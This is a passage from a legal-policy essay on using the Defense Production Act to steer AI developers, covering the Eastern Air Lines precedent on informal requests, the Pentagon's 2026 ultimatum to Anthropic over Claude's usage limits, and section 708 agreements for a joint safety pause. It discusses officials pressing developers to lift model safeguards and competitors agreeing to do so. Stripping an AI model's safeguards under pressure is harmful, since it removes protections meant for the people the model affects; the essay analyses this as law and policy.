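The trial judge told the jury that only formal ratings and directives could excuse a delay, and Eastern won about $24.6 million. The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. Eastern's contracts excused delays caused by acts of government and "governmental priorities", and the court held that the informal requests were among these. It also held that section 707's protection from liability covers informal requests as well as written orders.

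The court pointed out that judges had read procurement laws from the First World War the same way. In 1950 the Secretary of Commerce had told Congress that the government would try voluntary methods first and keep its mandatory powers as a "big stick". A stricter rule would also have penalized suppliers that cooperated quickly and protected those that waited for a formal order.

### What a developer could rely on after a phone call

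Suppose a defense official calls an AI developer and asks for 200 units of model capacity a day by Friday, adding that a rated order will follow if the company hesitates. The developer cuts service to a business customer, and the customer sues. The *Eastern* ruling gives the developer a good defense, because the government could have formally ordered the same capacity. The customer's position would be weaker than Eastern's, because Eastern's planes had a DO rating and the customer's service had no rating.

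The developer would still have to prove that the request caused the cut. Eastern argued that mismanagement at Douglas had caused the delays, and the Fifth Circuit left that question for the new jury. A developer with idle servers would probably lose on this point. The developer would also need evidence of the request. McDonnell Douglas had letters showing that senior officials had approved the policy, but a developer might have only its own notes of a call. The ruling also doesn't bind federal courts in California, where several of the largest developers are based.

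The court's reasoning depends on the government having the power it hinted at. The court thought suppliers would have resisted in vain, because the officials behind the requests could have changed the ratings themselves. The outcome is less clear if the official asks the developer to make its model refuse certain questions from everyone. Nothing in Title I clearly allows such an order, so a judge might decide that the request had nothing to do with the Act. The developer could reply that section 707 protects compliance even with orders that later prove invalid. It might not need that argument if its contracts let it change its models whenever it likes.

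Officials could therefore use informal pressure to correct a model as well as to obtain one. They would need no written finding, approved program or delivery date, and a developer that agreed would have no order to challenge in court. GAO's count of rated orders would not include their request. But officials would have no right to correct the model, so a developer could refuse and carry on until officials found a formal power to use.

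### Leverage in February 2026

Baker observes that the mere availability of a power is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation". Baker's example is the Biden administration's vaccine program, in which officials got much of what they wanted by consulting manufacturers and giving their supply contracts priority, without invoking the broader allocation power. Rozenshtein made a similar point about Anthropic the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, writing that the threat only had to be "credible enough to change behavior".

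Several of Anthropic's competitors had already agreed to at least some of the Pentagon's terms. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on February 15 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary user guardrails for unclassified Pentagon work. An official said that one of the three had also accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard for classified and unclassified uses. DeepLearning.AI's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk* reported that xAI agreed on February 23, the day before the ultimatum, to let the military use Grok in classified systems under that standard. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises of its five-year existence* (2026) said Meta was also willing to comply, and thought its competitors' willingness left Anthropic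 with limited bargaining power.

Hegseth's ultimatum can't explain agreements that came before it, although the companies presumably knew about the Act. OpenAI's agreement on classified work came later, on the evening of February 27. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force". If the contract contains those limits, the department accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had refused Anthropic. But "human responsibility" is vaguer than a rule that a person must choose each target, so the two companies' positions may differ more than they appear to.

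Anthropic conceded very little in response to the threat. The company kept both of its limits and offered to help the department switch to another supplier. It had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions months earlier. The department fell out with the only company that had supplied AI for its classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). An official had already admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly.

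Comparing this case with *Eastern* suggests when this kind of leverage works. Pratt & Whitney faced requests that the government could easily have turned into orders, and complying mainly meant delivering some engines late. Anthropic faced a legally doubtful demand, and complying would have meant giving up a position it had publicly defended. Hegseth was also threatening to cut the company off, so its executives had reason to doubt that he would force it to stay.

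A single refusal is weak evidence about the government's leverage in general, because companies that give in quietly have little reason to announce it. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 is a better example of pressure working. But only two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to take a request seriously.

### Voluntary agreements under section 708

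Section 708 of the Act also provides a formal procedure for competing companies to agree, under government supervision, on who will make what and how much. Antitrust law normally forbids such agreements.

The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. An official can then work out an agreement with the companies and detailed plans of action for carrying it out. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved with a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. Companies that follow the approved plans have a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases.

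Baker thinks the section is so confusing that its drafters might have been trying to deter people from using it. FEMA still used it in August 2020 to sponsor an agreement on making and distributing protective equipment, vaccines and other pandemic supplies. Meetings under the section are supposed to be public, but officials may close them, as FEMA did, if companies would have to reveal trade secrets.

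President Trump made a new finding on June 11, 2026, citing limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks in the munitions industry. The finding let the Secretary of War arrange voluntary agreements (Federal Register, 2026). Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial base policy, had pushed for this for nine months. He wanted to present supply problems to companies and let them "essentially collude", according to *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026).

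A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, lists solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems among the scarcest parts. Under the agreement, two missile makers that depend on the same igniter factory could, for example, compare their schedules and decide whose missiles get the next batch. Without it, their lawyers would probably stop them from discussing this.

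### Whether developers could agree on safety

Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use section 708 to pause training together. This fits the Act better than a forced halt under Title I. A section 708 agreement must help provide for the national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure, but it need not increase production. Developers could therefore argue for an agreement to hold back models that are unusually good at hacking until power companies had repaired their software.

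Relying on the June finding would be unwise. The president delegated his authority in general terms, but every reason he gave concerned munitions. A cautious developer would want a new finding that mentioned AI.

Satisfying the Attorney General could be harder. Developers can probably warn each other about ways around their safeguards, or design a common test, with little antitrust risk, so the Attorney General might conclude that they don't need an agreement under section 708. They would need one for a joint pause, because competitors who agree to withhold a product are doing much of what antitrust law is meant to prevent. But to approve a pause, the Attorney General would have to find that nothing less restrictive would work. An agreement to delay only those models that fail a shared safety test would be less restrictive, and so has the best chance of approval.

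Section 708 would remove a legal obstacle to caution, but developers would still have commercial reasons to release models quickly. Suppose three developers agree not to release any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, and one of them finds that its new model does. Under the agreement, it delays the release for two months to add safeguards. It loses customers during the delay because its competitors' models pass the test and stay on sale. The developer could leave the agreement, and a developer that never joined, including one abroad, would have no duty to delay.

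The agreement could also be abused. Large developers might design a test that smaller competitors couldn't afford to run, and outsiders would struggle to notice if officials closed the meetings to protect trade secrets. Participation might not be entirely voluntary either, if the department inviting developers was also a major customer that had recently threatened one of them.

### A stopgap while Congress has not legislated

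Supporters of using the Act on AI argue that the government should use the powers it already has. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a 2024 Center for American Progress report by Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues, included the Act among powers the White House could use and said that agencies "cannot and should not wait". It presented its proposals as options for discussion and said each needed further vetting.

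Baker suggests more specifically that the government could use section 705 to forecast breakthroughs in AI. Baker would rather debate and test the Act's limits now than during a crisis, when officials are more likely to overreach and a lawsuit could delay urgent work. The Act's regular renewals also give Congress the chance to clarify it.

This argument is strongest for gathering information. Biden's administration sent its first mandatory survey to AI developers within three months of his 2023 order, when Congress had passed no law requiring such reports. But Trump revoked the order less than a year after that survey. Companies plan data centers and training programs years ahead, so they have little reason to build their safety work around a stopgap that any new president can cancel in a day.

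Critics think the Act is the wrong law to use on AI developers. Mehra groups Biden's AI order with Trump's order to keep meat plants open and Biden's measures on infant formula as uses of the Act with no direct connection to national defense. Concern about peacetime use predates the AI order. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he warned that in peacetime section 705 "would intrude inappropriately" in the lives of people who own and work in businesses.

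The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation* adds that overusing the Act endangers its legitimate use in real crises. This could happen if Congress responded by cutting back the powers. The risk looks modest so far, since the pending House bill would narrow section 705 but leave the military's ordinary priority orders largely unchanged.

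The critics' better argument is that the Act sets no safety standard. It does not define a safe model, specify a test or give a developer a way to show that it has fixed a fault. A drug company can dispute a regulator's evidence about its drug's safety. By contrast, if the president deemed a change to a model necessary for the national defense, the developer could argue that the Act did not authorize the order, but a court would be reluctant to consider whether the model was dangerous.

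Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, because the question of which values to build into it is too important for "a Cold War-era production statute". He thinks that if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been more comfortable selling to the military and the threat would never have arisen.

Legislation could probably have settled the dispute over surveillance. Amodei objected that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do. If Congress had updated the law, the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" would automatically have included the new limits. Legislation might not have settled the dispute over weapons, because Amodei also doubted that Claude was reliable enough for them. Congress could require tests before the military used a model to choose targets, but Anthropic might still disagree with the standard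 for passing.

### The power to add safeguards and the power to remove them

Another objection is that a power broad enough to make developers add safeguards is also broad enough to make them remove safeguards. The objection is strongest when both uses depend on the same words. Allocating chips only to developers that meet safety requirements would depend on the phrase "upon such conditions". The government could also have cited that phrase in 2026 to make Anthropic drop its restrictions on Claude. A judge who read it broadly to allow the first use would have trouble reading it narrowly to block the second, because the Act lets the president decide what the national defense requires.

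Reactions to the two episodes suggest that people's views of the Act depended partly on what the government wanted to use it for. Republicans called Biden's reporting requirement "overreach", as Rozenshtein points out, yet a Republican administration later threatened to use far more coercive powers. The Center for American Progress published the 2024 report that recommended using existing powers, including the Act. Two years later, its *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example of the AI Giant Anthropic* called the Pentagon's threats "unprecedented".

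Each side had reason to want a narrow reading of the Act in one of the two years and a broad reading in the other. Neither side necessarily contradicted itself, since someone can support requiring safety reports and oppose forcing a company to drop its limits, or think that military needs justify more compulsion than consumer protection does.

The best reply to the objection is that the two administrations relied on different powers. Biden used section 705, which lets the government collect information but not remove a safeguard, so a later president could not have used his order as authority to retrain Claude. Rozenshtein does identify one drawback of the 2023 order, that it makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't reach AI at all, but this drawback is small because the Act's definitions were already broad enough to cover AI. Leaving the Act alone also would not have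 protected developers from Biden's successor, since only Congress can take the powers away.

The reply works for section 705 but not for the allocation power. That power is probably better suited to removing limits than to adding them, because Congress had in mind something close to a customer asking for a service. A department that wants fewer restrictions fits that description, but a government that wants a safer model for the public does not, because it isn't buying anything.
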